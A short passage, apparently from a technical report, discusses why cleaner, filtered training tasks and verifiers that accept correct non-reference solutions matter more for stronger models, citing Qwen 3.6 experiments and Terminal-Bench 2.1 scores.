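Faulty tasks may be part of the reason, since Yao and colleagues' filtered tasks improved the same Qwen 3.6 model more than the full June set did on both benchmarks. A capable model may need cleaner tests because it has fewer basic mistakes left to correct, so test errors make up a larger share of what it can learn from. This is a guess, because no experiment has varied model strength and test quality together.

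Useful training tasks become harder to make as models improve. A task has to be hard enough that the model sometimes fails, but for a reason it can learn to avoid, and the verifier has to accept correct solutions even when they differ from the reference. The strongest starting model in these experiments scored 49.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 91.4%, so the public results can't show how much the same methods would add to a leading model.
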